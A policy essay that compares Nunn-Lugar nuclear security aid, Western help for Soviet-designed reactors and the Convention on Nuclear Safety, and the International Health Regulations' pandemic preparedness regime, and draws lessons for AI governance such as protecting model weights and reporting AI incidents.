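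The three governments wanted more than help with transport. Kazakhstan's president asked Nunn and Lugar how much money his country could expect. Ukraine was harder to persuade. A 1993 American memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, proposed a security agreement to make Ukraine's parliament more favourable to START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Budapest in December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect the borders of Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus and not to use force or economic coercion against them. Ukraine also received fuel for its nuclear power stations in exchange for the warheads.

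Assistance made these commitments affordable, while the treaties specified what each country would give up and allowed others to check that it had. Nobody can say what would have happened with only one of the two. Koch argues that economic hardship could have increased the temptation to keep the weapons, so the money may have made countries more willing to give them up as well as more able to. The promises in the Budapest Memorandum turned out to be weak. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and the memorandum provided no means of enforcement.

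Koch notes that START II, signed in 1993, would have moved its final deadline several years earlier if the United States helped pay to destroy Russian weapons. The treaty never entered into force, but its terms show that both governments regarded aid and binding limits as parts of one bargain.

The Energy Department's work on Russian nuclear material came much closer to the assistance-only model, because no treaty required Russia to guard its weapons material to a particular standard or to let foreigners check.

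### Sites that Russia kept closed

Russia opened many places that had been secret for decades, but it controlled how much access the Americans had. GAO reported that the Energy Department worked at 25 sites, seven of them in the closed cities of the nuclear weapons complex. Russia refused to include major facilities in three other closed cities that had produced weapons material. As early as 2001, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* warned that further progress depended on access to sensitive sites, and that the department had no regular way to check whether the systems it had installed still worked.

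Biological weapons caused the most serious dispute. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a secret programme, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to allow visits to one another's biological sites. The visits began with civilian institutes. The Russian defence ministry never opened its own laboratories, such as those in Sergiev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg. Russian officials demanded equal access to Western military and commercial sites, and the visits lapsed in the mid-1990s.

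Nunn-Lugar later paid for security and joint research at civilian institutes that had once worked on biological weapons, but the military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. Assistance therefore reached scientists who needed money but revealed little about the military sites, where a weapons programme was most likely to have continued. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it offered no other way to check those sites.

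### The end of cooperation

Russia soon became embarrassed by the terms it had accepted in 1992. When the umbrella agreement came up for renewal in 1999, Russia asked for changes to the rules on liability, taxes, audits and immunity. Koch believes the Russian government saw these rules as left over from a time when it was too inexperienced and too eager for good relations to negotiate well. The United States refused any major change, and in May the Pentagon told its contractors to prepare to shut down.

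The ministries that benefited from the programme helped save it. Russia agreed to apply the extension provisionally until its parliament ratified it, so the work continued on nearly the same terms.

In 2012, this solution was no longer enough. Russia was richer and needed the money less, and in October it rejected an American proposal to renew the agreement, calling the proposal "not consistent with our ideas" about future cooperation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center also described liability as a constant point of dispute and said that many Russian officials disliked depending on a foreign power for their country's security.

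A narrower arrangement replaced the umbrella agreement in June 2013. Work on nuclear security continued, while Russia took over destroying its missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. Horner and Collina reported in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that the Obama administration presented this as an adjustment, but some congressional staff saw it as the end of the programme. In December 2014, after its seizure of Crimea and the American sanctions that followed, Russia ended nearly all the remaining cooperation. Congress has largely barred new spending on nuclear security in Russia since fiscal year 2015.

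Inspections under a binding treaty lasted longer. New START, the 2010 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, gave the United States and Russia the right to inspect each other's bases. The inspections continued for more than five years after the aid programme collapsed, until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, so a legal duty didn't guarantee access either. Reciprocity may explain the difference just as well as the legal duty does, since Russian inspectors could also visit American bases, whereas Russia was mainly a recipient under Nunn-Lugar.

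### Did Russia maintain the upgrades?

Much of the planned work was complete when cooperation ended, but GAO could not determine how much because the Energy Department's records had gaps. At one site, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were only partly installed. At another, Russia stopped a $1 million project to move the guards' building closer to the places they protected.

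American teams had also rated how well each site could run its systems without help, for instance whether it trained its own staff, budgeted for spare parts and tested its alarms. Between GAO's 2010 report and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. That is progress, although the raters worked for the programme. Many sites still had low ratings, and the final reports raised concerns about funding, guards and testing.

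There is little evidence about what happened next. Few Americans have visited the sites since 2014, and Russia refused GAO's requests for interviews. The experts and officials GAO consulted thought that Russian regulations had improved, partly through limited technical work that continued after 2014, but they did not know whether sites obeyed them. Fines were apparently negligible. Experts outside government thought Russia had probably kept up its defences against outsiders but paid too little attention to theft by employees.

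Removing nuclear material has been easier than protecting it in place. In 2009 the United States began a worldwide effort to secure vulnerable material within four years. GAO found that the effort removed or disposed of over 400 kg more uranium and plutonium than its target of 1,201 kg, but improved protection at only 32 of the 43 buildings planned. A guarded building also needs staff, repairs and new equipment every year, so the contrast between Kazakhstan and Russia may be due as much to the difference in tasks as to the treaties. But a duty to admit outsiders would at least have made it easier to learn whether Russia had maintained the upgrades.

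### The international rules on guarding nuclear material

Some international rules on nuclear security exist, but governments designed them to leave most decisions to individual states. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, mainly required states to protect civilian material during international transport and to punish theft. Apart from the duties it imposed, it expressly preserved each state's sovereign rights over the domestic use, storage and transport of such material.

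An amendment adopted in 2005 extended the duty to civilian material and facilities inside each country, but it did not enter into force until 2016. Each party must now maintain a system to prevent theft and sabotage. Responsibility for this system "rests entirely with that State", and governments need apply the amendment's main principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The amendment excludes material kept for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the weapons material in Russia that most worried the Americans.

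The convention contains some precise terms. Its most sensitive category of material includes 2 kg or more of fresh plutonium and 5 kg or more of fresh uranium-235 enriched to at least 20% (Lackner and Kara, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*). But a state that fails to guard such material faces no international inspection. It has to report its laws and regulations, whereas parties to the treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations must submit reports for other members to review.

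The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives more detailed guidance in INFCIRC/225, first issued in 1975 and revised several times since. Its recommendations to states cover guards, barriers, alarms and the testing of security systems, but they are not legally binding by themselves. A supplier can make them binding through a contract or an agreement, and the United States has long required countries that buy its nuclear technology to protect material to a comparable level.

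The IAEA also sends teams of foreign experts to compare a country's security with the convention and the recommendations. These missions began in the 1990s and take place only when a government invites them. The host decides whether to publish the team's report and which of its advice to follow. A public list of weaknesses would help thieves, but secrecy prevents other countries from judging whether the host has corrected those weaknesses.

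The UN Security Council went somewhat further in 2004. Resolution 1540 requires every state to develop and maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection for nuclear material, and invites states to help others meet this requirement if they can. The resolution covers states that never joined the convention, but it does not define an adequate level of protection or provide for inspections.

### Could the same approach work for AI?

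A similar programme for AI would help laboratories protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Donors could pay for secure computers, staff checks and records of who copies the files. Most owners would welcome protection against theft, much as Russia wanted to keep its uranium away from terrorists.

Lackner and Kara's study came out of meetings in 2025 where AI developers and nuclear security experts discussed how to stop criminals from using AI to attack nuclear facilities. Lackner and Kara explain that a terrorist group might be able to design a crude bomb from public information, but the material is scarce and mostly under guard. Getting it is the main obstacle, which is why physical security is so valuable in the nuclear field.

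Model weights are much harder to contain than uranium because they can be copied. Once the Americans had flown the uranium out of Ulba, Kazakhstan no longer had it, but moving one copy of a model to a safer building does not protect the others. An AI programme would therefore have to rely on continuous protection, and the results of that part of the American effort are now unknown.

Kazakhstan also had no use for its uranium, whereas a frontier developer's models are its most valuable property. Better security would make theft less likely, but it would not give the developer a reason to train a less dangerous model or delay its release. The United States and China also do not need aid the way Russia did in 1992. If they tried to help secure each other's laboratories, each would probably keep its military ones closed to the other, as Russia kept its military biological laboratories closed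 to the Americans.

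## Western help for Soviet-designed reactors and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and fallout reached Scandinavia. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000) counted 59 Soviet-designed power reactors still running in eight countries. Western experts considered 25 of them far below international standards and too expensive to upgrade. Fourteen were RBMKs, the Chernobyl type, and 11 were an early kind of pressurised-water reactor. None of the 25 had a containment structure, usually a steel-lined concrete dome, to hold in radioactive material after a severe accident.

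Russia and the United States had both wanted to keep uranium away from thieves. Donors and reactor owners had less similar aims, because the donors wanted the riskiest reactors closed and the owners wanted the electricity.

### The Munich programme

At their Munich summit in July 1992, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, offered a programme of help for Soviet-designed reactors. The G7's *Economic Declaration* (1992) stated that each country was responsible for the safety of its own nuclear power plants. The programme would first pay for safer operation, quick technical repairs and stronger regulators, and then examine whether other sources of energy could replace the worst reactors. It set no dates for closing them and did not make the help depend on closure, so it began very close to the assistance-only model.

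The donors disagreed about who should control the money. The Independent reported that European governments wanted a large joint effort, while the United States, Canada and Japan preferred to deal directly with each recipient. The newspaper said the Americans also wanted the most profitable contracts for their own companies.

In 1993 the G7 created the Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends mainly to former communist countries. Time's *Money for Red Nukes* reported a target of $700 million but a first payment of only $75 million, of which $61 million came from Germany and France. These two countries had the most to gain because they were the G7 members most exposed to fallout from eastern Europe. By the end of 2023 the account had received over €440 million, according to EBRD's *Nuclear Safety Account*.

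Most of the help went through direct agreements instead. By November 1999, donors had contributed a total of about $1.9 billion, including roughly $750 million from the European Union (EU) and $545 million from the United States. Of the total, $734 million went to Russia and $629 million to Ukraine.

### Safer operation of the same reactors

The United States paid to train more than 6,000 plant operators. It also paid for seven control-room simulators and for computer displays that let staff at eight reactors monitor the safety systems. Operators at the Khmelnytskyy plant in Ukraine, who had previously trained from books, told GAO that simulator practice had helped them handle a real incident without shutting down the reactor, which would have cost $600,000 in lost sales. The United States also equipped an emergency centre for Ukraine's nuclear regulator, whose staff earned $40 to $80 a month,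 less than the operators they supervised.

Plants still lacked basic equipment such as fire doors. Soviet nuclear plants had over 100 fires between 1980 and 1988, and donors paid to replace wooden doors with metal fire doors at a few sites. In 1999, Ukraine needed about 2,000 more metal doors. A Ukrainian company could make them but had stopped because the plants could not afford them.

Experts from 32 countries and organisations met in Vienna in June 1999 and agreed that safety had improved. Nobody could say by how much, because the plants had only recently begun to record standard safety data. Hungary and the Czech Republic had improved most and Russia least, although Russia's share of the spending was about $31 million per reactor and Hungary's about $10 million. Hungary had none of the 25 riskiest reactors and a healthier economy, so the figures don't prove that the money in Russia was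 wasted.

Some of the help may have prolonged the danger. Safety experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the IAEA told GAO that it had encouraged owners to keep the riskiest reactors running. In May 1999 Russia's economy minister thanked the donors for helping his country modernise its plants, including those the donors wanted closed. The United States tried to avoid prolonging the reactors' use by refusing to supply parts that would extend their lives, such as a replacement main steam valve at one of the older plants. But almost any safety improvement makes it easier to justify running a reactor for longer.

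Safety studies created a similar problem. Lithuanian officials cited calculated accident frequencies as proof that one of their RBMKs had become safer. Several American experts found this misleading, because such figures depend heavily on the data and assumptions behind them. A frontier developer could likewise use good results from a donor-funded test to defend a release that the donor thinks unwise.

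### Grants with closing dates

The Nuclear Safety Account attached conditions to its grants. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted $28 million and agreed to close four older reactors at its Kozloduy plant by 1998 if it had enough replacement energy. Bulgaria could not afford to develop any, and the reactors ran past the deadline. Lithuania accepted $38 million in 1994 and agreed to stop one of its two RBMKs at Ignalina by mid-1998 unless its own safety authority granted a new licence, which it did. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) had already found that none of the riskiest reactors had closed and that Armenia had restarted one.

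Russia did not accept firm closing dates. It received about $79 million for three plants and agreed that further operation would depend on safety studies and permits from its regulator. In 1998 the EBRD concluded that the regulator did not feel bound by these conditions. Russia did give way on liability, which also caused disputes over American weapons aid. It promised that Western companies would not be responsible for any nuclear accident, according to The Moscow Times' *EBRD Offers Safety Loan*.

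The grants were far smaller than the cost of closure. The World Bank and other institutions estimated in 1993 that replacing the riskiest reactors would cost about $21 billion, and even that figure assumed that the countries' economies would improve. An EBRD official told GAO that the grants were too small to determine whether a country closed its reactors.

### Which reactors closed

EU membership was a much bigger reward. The EU expected applicants to close, as early as possible, any reactor they could not bring up to international standards at a reasonable cost. In November 1999, Slovakia agreed to close its two oldest reactors, known as Bohunice V1, though no donor had offered money for closing them.

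The table shows what happened to the 25 reactors that most worried Western experts in 2000.

| Plant | Number of reactors | What outsiders offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 2 | $38 million grant, then EU membership | Closed at the end of 2004 and 2009 |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | 4 | $28 million grant, then EU membership | Two closed at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 |
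| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | 2 | EU membership | Closed at the end of 2006 and 2008 |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | 1 | About $2.3 billion in expected loans and grants | Closed in December 2000 |
| Metsamor, Armenia | 1 | Possible loan of about $70 million for a gas plant | Still running 20 years after the agreed date of 2004 |
| Five plants in Russia | 15 | $79 million in grants | None closed before 2016 |

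By the end of 2009, all eight reactors in the countries that joined the EU had closed, but none of the 16 in Russia and Armenia had. Dependence on nuclear power doesn't explain this difference by itself, because in 1997 nuclear power supplied 83% of Lithuania's electricity and only 14% of Russia's, although some of the Russian plants also heated nearby towns. Russia had designed the reactors, and its officials said no technical study had shown that the older ones should close. Armenia had closed Metsamor after an earthquake in 1988, then restarted one reactor in 1995 during a severe energy shortage.

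Countries that wanted to join the EU may also have been readier to adopt Western safety standards in any case. Bulgaria and Lithuania are better evidence because each can be compared with its own past. Both had promised closures in return for small grants and then kept the reactors running. They committed to firm dates only when EU membership was at stake. By then their reactors were older and their economies had begun to recover, which may have helped persuade them, but Lithuanians had not turned against the Ignalina plant. In a 2008 referendum most voters wanted to keep it open, though turnout was too low for the result to be valid.

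Lithuania had already been a member for four years, so the EU could no longer refuse to admit it. The second Ignalina reactor still closed on schedule. The prospect of membership had persuaded Lithuania to accept the closure date in its accession treaty, and that date remained binding under EU law after Lithuania joined. The European Commission and 14 governments had also set up a fund in 2001 to help Lithuania dismantle the plant and develop other energy projects, according to the EBRD's *Ignalina Nuclear Power Plant*.

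Chernobyl's closure depended more directly on money. In 1995 Ukraine agreed with the G7 to close the plant by 2000, and the two sides expected about $2.3 billion in loans and grants for this. One of the last two reactors closed in 1996 because Ukraine could not afford to replace worn parts. The closure of the last one remained in doubt until well into 2000. A deputy energy minister complained that the G7 had not kept its financial promises, and the plant's managers opposed closure. The plant employed about 6,000 people, and the United States supported a laboratory to employ displaced workers, which it hoped would eventually have about 100 staff.

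Ukraine closed Chernobyl's last working reactor on 15 December 2000. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the EBRD had approved a $215 million loan towards two replacement reactors, on condition that Chernobyl stayed closed. Ukraine rejected the loan's terms a year later and finished the new reactors largely without it, but kept Chernobyl closed. The money probably helped, although Ukraine was giving up only one of its 14 reactors, at the plant with the worst reputation in the world.

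Chernobyl still needs foreign money. A Russian attack in February 2025 damaged the shelter over the destroyed reactor. In April 2026 the EBRD agreed to pay €30 million towards repairs that a Ukrainian minister expected to cost €500 million, according to Interfax's *EBRD opens account to restore Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant's New Safe Confinement* (2026).

### A binding treaty with general duties

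At Munich the G7 had also called for a treaty on reactor safety. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it took effect in 1996. Entry into force required 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with a reactor that had already operated (IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994)). By 2010 every country with a working nuclear power station had joined, but Iran, which was about to start its first, had not.

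The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its members to pass nuclear safety laws, maintain an independent regulator, check the design and location of plants, and prepare for emergencies. These duties are binding, but the Convention contains no detailed technical standards because its negotiators wanted countries with dangerous reactors to join.

Under the Convention, a country that cannot bring an old reactor up to an acceptable level of safety should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. But the timing may take into account the country's energy supply and the social and economic effects of closure. Bulgaria and Russia could have used this provision to justify waiting.

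Members of the convention report every three years on how they have carried out their duties and submit the reports to peer review. Governments send each other written questions in advance, more than 4,000 before the 2008 meeting, and then discuss the reports confidentially in six groups in Vienna. The six countries with the most reactors always sit in different groups. The convention has no compulsory inspections or penalties, and the IAEA's safety experts, like its nuclear security teams, visit only by invitation.

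### Whether peer review changed practice

The most detailed evaluation is GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010), which surveyed all 64 parties then bound by the Convention. Half replied, but these 32 operated 404 of the world's 437 power reactors. Nearly all said the Convention had helped strengthen safety at home and worldwide.

GAO also found some specific changes. Chinese and Pakistani representatives said that the Convention had influenced their countries to make their regulators more independent. After other members raised questions in 2008, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with state governments and plant operators. Contacts at the meetings led Russia and Finland to develop a better way for their plants to communicate.

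This evidence is useful, but it comes mostly from officials who take part in the process and have reason to value it. It cannot show how much the risk of an accident fell, because the Convention has no common measures of safety. Half of the respondents thought the lack of such measures made the Convention less useful.

Confidentiality has mixed effects. Some governments said it had made their reports more complete, and about two-thirds of respondents opposed letting the public watch the meetings. But the public learns little about each country's record. Thirty of 55 members published their reports on the IAEA website in 2005, and fewer did so in 2008.

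Countries also need resources to take part in peer review. Half of the respondents said a lack of resources had limited their attendance, and more than three-quarters could not send people to every group. A similar system for AI would probably need to pay for experts from poorer countries to attend, or those countries would have little part in examining the countries that build the models.

The Fukushima accident in March 2011 exposed a more serious weakness. An earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The Convention requires members to keep the regulation of nuclear power effectively separate from its promotion. Japan had belonged to the Convention from the start and had been through four rounds of peer review, yet its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had the money and engineers to create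 an independent regulator earlier, but did not do so until 2012.

### The Swiss proposal and the Vienna Declaration

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention. It would have required countries to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants to identify and make appropriate improvements. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* explained that the amendment would have been legally binding and would have put pressure on owners to bring old plants closer to the standard of new ones.

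At a meeting that ended in April 2014, two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. Dahl reports in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that the United States lobbied against the amendment and that Russia and Canada also signalled opposition. A European diplomat said that opponents saw it as "a matter of national sovereignty". The amendment could also have raised the industry's costs. American officials argued that it would take many years to come into force, that some members might never ratify it, and that the dispute would damage the Convention.

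The warning about delay was reasonable, because the 2005 amendment on guarding nuclear material had still not come into force. But that objection applies to almost any treaty amendment, and it's hard to separate from the question of cost. The United States had about 100 reactors, most of them decades old, while Switzerland had five and had already decided to give up nuclear power.

The amendment needed a two-thirds majority, but the members agreed to proceed by consensus, so a single opponent could block it. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the talks, concluded that the members could not agree on the Swiss text and proposed a declaration instead. He feared a "two tiered, two speed" system in which some countries accepted stricter rules than others. The conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety on 9 February 2015. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear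 safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) cites diplomats who said the United States had derailed the amendment.

The Declaration keeps much of the Swiss proposal's substance (text in IAEA's *Summary Report*, 2015). New plants should avoid releases large enough to require long-term protective measures. Owners of existing plants should assess them regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. The principles are not binding, and members follow them only "as appropriate". In return, the principles applied immediately, without ratification, and members agreed to cover them in their next reports and peer review. The head of the Swiss regulator called the result a success for his country (ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*).

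Many improvements came before the Declaration. Grossi told the conference that nearly all members with nuclear plants had reassessed the plants' safety since Fukushima or had promised to do so. The accident had given them a strong reason to act, which may weaken as memories fade. EU countries did accept a binding version in July 2014, when they wrote a similar design objective into EU law while the global talks were still under way.

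## Pandemic preparedness under the International Health Regulations

Disease control is closer to a weakest-link problem than reactor safety is, because an outbreak that one country fails to notice can spread to all the others. Partly for this reason, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted new International Health Regulations in 2005. The Regulations legally require almost every state to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. But the WHO cannot punish a state that fails to do so, and poorer countries depend on voluntary donors for help with the cost.

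### What states must detect and report

By the 1990s the earlier regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not oblige China to report SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. Chinese officials played down its spread for months in 2002 and 2003. The 2005 version covers any event that could threaten public health in other countries, including chemical and radioactive releases.

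Officials use a short questionnaire to decide whether the state must notify the WHO of a suspicious event. A case of any of four diseases, such as smallpox or a new type of human flu, always requires notification. For other events, officials ask whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could cross borders, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours.

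The Regulations took effect in June 2007 and gave states five years to build the capacity to detect, assess, report and respond to such events. The WHO divided this into eight core capacities, including laws, laboratories, surveillance and trained staff, and added requirements for ports and airports. States also promised to help one another "to the extent possible", so any duty to fund these systems was much weaker than the duty to build them.

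No inspectors check whether a state has complied with the Regulations. Their current text, circulated in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), uses "verification" to mean information that a state itself gives the WHO about an event on its territory.

COVID-19 showed how much this system depends on the state concerned. The WHO learned of the first cluster of cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a local health notice and press reports. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. China had built a national electronic reporting system after SARS, so a lack of equipment does not explain the delay.

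A country can also suffer economic losses for reporting an outbreak promptly. South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and many countries stopped flights from southern Africa within days. The Regulations limit such restrictions, but governments often ignore the limits, as they did when they imposed blanket travel bans during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Better laboratories help a country find an outbreak sooner, but they do not reduce the losses that follow from reporting it. A duty to report AI incidents would have the same weakness if the country that reported first expected to lose business.

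### Missed deadlines

Only 42 of 193 states said they had built the required capacities by June 2012, according to the WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015). Another 118 asked for two more years and received them. By November 2014, 64 states said they had the capacities, 81 had asked for a second extension, and 48 had not told the WHO their intentions.

The Regulations allowed a second extension only in exceptional circumstances. The WHO's review committee nevertheless advised granting one to every state that had asked, and to any that asked later. States had cited small populations, natural disasters, shortages of money and staff, and in one case three decades of conflict.

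Many of these states lacked the capacity to comply. None of the 47 countries in the WHO's African region said it had met the standard by 2014, compared with 18 of 27 in the western Pacific. Fining a government that could not afford a laboratory would have left it with less money to build one. But the committee also criticised governments for focusing on extending the deadline instead of expanding their capacities, and for leaving the work to health ministries when it also involved farming, transport and other departments.

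The deadline did give governments a common list of tasks and a date by which to account for their progress. The committee noted considerable progress, including better warning systems and closer cooperation between human and animal health services, and credited it to states, the WHO and donors together. However, all the figures came from self-assessments, and the committee found that the information varied in quality and reliability. Some of the 48 states that did not report may have met the standard.

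### Voluntary evaluations and outside money

The Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, most of them in three countries with very weak health systems. Governments responded by increasing assistance and outside evaluation, but did not change the binding duty.

The United States and its partners launched the Global Health Security Agenda in February 2014, shortly before the WHO announced the epidemic. The Agenda is a voluntary partnership with shared targets for work such as disease surveillance and laboratory testing. According to Legge's (2025) history of the capacity requirement, the United States was funding 30 countries by that September. In 2015, the United States said it would spend more than $1 billion in 17 of its partner countries.

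In 2016 the WHO introduced Joint External Evaluations. A country first rates itself from 1 to 5 in areas such as immunisation, laboratories and emergency response. Foreign experts then visit, discuss the evidence with local officials and agree on final scores. South Africa's evaluation in September 2024 took five days, according to the WHO. The experts visit only by invitation, as with the safety missions to nuclear plants, but the WHO normally publishes the reports.

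More than 100 countries had volunteered by early 2022, and more than 60 had written national action plans, according to *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022). That is high participation for a process with no penalty for staying away. It probably helped that donors use the reports to decide what to fund.

Some countries' scores have improved. Nigeria's overall score rose from 39% in 2017 to 54% in 2023. Between those assessments, Nigeria received foreign money and training and passed a law permanently establishing its disease control agency. The WHO also revised the scoring system during that time. Nigeria's system probably improved, but the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from foreign help.

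The World Bank has hosted a separate fund, the Pandemic Fund, since 2022. In its first two rounds, it awarded $885 million to projects in 75 countries, which had to add their own money or find other backers. The World Bank and the WHO had estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international finance, so the two rounds together came to about 8% of one year's shortfall.

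The money also depends on political decisions in a few rich countries. In July 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, which had paid for much of this work. A country that had used American grants for salaries still had to maintain the same capacities under the Regulations, but the United States had no binding duty to continue the grants.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

The pandemic allowed researchers to check whether countries with high scores did better. Most used both the Joint External Evaluations and the Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 using public information. An early comparison, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020), found that neither measure was correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died.

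Simple comparisons of reported COVID-19 deaths can make a well-prepared country look worse than a poorly prepared one that tests few people. Rich countries have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease, and they count deaths more completely.

Bollyky and colleagues tried to remove such distortions for 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They used modelled estimates of infections and deaths that allowed for under-reporting. They calculated what each country's infection rate would have been with average income, altitude, population density and seasonal conditions, and adjusted the share of infected people who died for age, body weight, smoking and other factors. They then compared these adjusted figures with preparedness scores, health-care capacity, and social and political conditions.

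Neither preparedness measure had a meaningful link to infection rates or to the share of infected people who died, and neither did the parts of the scores that covered detection and response. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but also low adjusted rates of infection and death. Trust predicted outcomes better. If the link is causal, raising trust in other people to Denmark's level wherever it was lower might have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government might have prevented about 13%.

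That estimate is conditional, and Bollyky and colleagues warned that they had not designed the study to identify causes. About 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. They also pointed out that the external evaluations are meant to find gaps in a country's system, not to predict its results in a pandemic.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, reached a more favourable result for 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would normally have occurred, so that a country's ability to diagnose COVID-19 mattered less. They divided each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the number it would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

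ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American death rate × number of people)

Suppose a town has 1,000 old people and 9,000 young people, and the American death rates are 2% and 0.1%. The expected number of deaths is 20 + 9, or 29. If 58 people died, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 2.

Before adjustment for age, countries with higher index scores had slightly more excess deaths (correlation 0.11). After adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths than their age structure would suggest. When income was also taken into account, a score 5 points higher was associated with an age-adjusted death ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a worldwide average of 1.79.

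This result depends heavily on which estimate of excess deaths is right. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre that also supplied the data for the 2022 study. When they switched to estimates by the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, the link disappeared. Only the part of the index that covers political and social conditions, such as effective government, still had a clear link to lower mortality. The estimates are least certain in countries that register few deaths, where donors often spend their money.

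Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that helped create the index. That doesn't make their calculations wrong, and they reported the results that went against them. But they also wrote that their analysis confirmed that preparation is effective in reducing deaths, which a comparison between countries can't establish. The United States had the highest score of any country but did worse than 40 of the other 56 rich countries in the study.

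Preparedness also affects how completely countries count deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma et al., 2024) reports that a 10% higher index score was associated with a 10.6% increase in the completeness of death counts. After correction for this, the same difference in scores was associated with a death rate 15.7% lower in the first 100 days of a country's epidemic and 10.3% lower over 300 days, though the second figure was barely distinguishable from zero. Better preparation may therefore have helped most at the start.

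*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of 59 countries from 2020 to 2024, weakens the case for the index again. Across the whole group, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in the first two years. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was no longer statistically significant in most years. Much of what the index measures may be the general advantage of living in a richer, better-run country. However, the study required complete monthly death records, so it left out most of the poorest countries.

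### What the scores leave out

These studies compared levels of capacity, regardless of who had paid for it, and didn't test assistance directly. The highest scores belong mostly to rich countries that received no help, so a correlation, whether weak or strong, doesn't show whether aid worked. The same caution applies to scores for how ready countries are for AI.

Comparing countries that received aid with those that did not would also be misleading, because donors choose countries with weak health systems. In a possible sign of this problem, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries that had undergone external evaluations of their human and animal health services had slightly higher mortality ratios than others, but the difference largely disappeared once they adjusted for income. A better study would follow similar countries with and without aid over time and compare how quickly they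 detected and contained outbreaks of several diseases.

Individual outbreaks offer better evidence that assistance can work. In July 2014, a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of well over 10 million people. Nigeria moved experienced staff to the Ebola response from its existing polio emergency centre, which the Gates Foundation and American health officials had helped to establish. They traced the traveller's contacts, and the outbreak ended with 20 cases and eight deaths. Nigeria wanted to stop the disease as much as its donors did, so it used the capacity they had helped to build.

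Assistance helps much less when a country has laboratories and trained staff but its leaders ignore advice or lose the public's trust. Bollyky and colleagues concluded that existing preparedness scores fail to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. Donors can pay for a public information campaign but can't easily make people believe their own government.

### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

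After COVID-19, governments negotiated amendments to the Regulations and adopted them on 1 June 2024. The amendments introduced a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to name an authority to coordinate its compliance. They also created a financing mechanism to identify shortfalls and help countries find money. Contributions are voluntary, so the amendments still don't oblige rich countries to pay.

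An amendment to the Regulations binds every party that does not object in time, whereas amendments to most treaties bind only the states that ratify them. For the 2024 amendments, the deadline for most parties was 19 July 2025. This procedure makes the rules much faster to update, but a state can acquire new duties without a vote in its parliament.

The day before the deadline, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that the United States rejected the amendments. The US government claimed that the new text would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. It also objected to vague wording and said the WHO might put political aims such as solidarity before a fast response.

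The claim about lockdowns was wrong. The amended Regulations define the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice", as the 2005 text already did. They also preserve each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The suspicion had some basis in the negotiations. One proposal in 2022 would have removed the word "non-binding", and another would have committed states to following the WHO's recommendations. Governments dropped both ideas before adopting the text.

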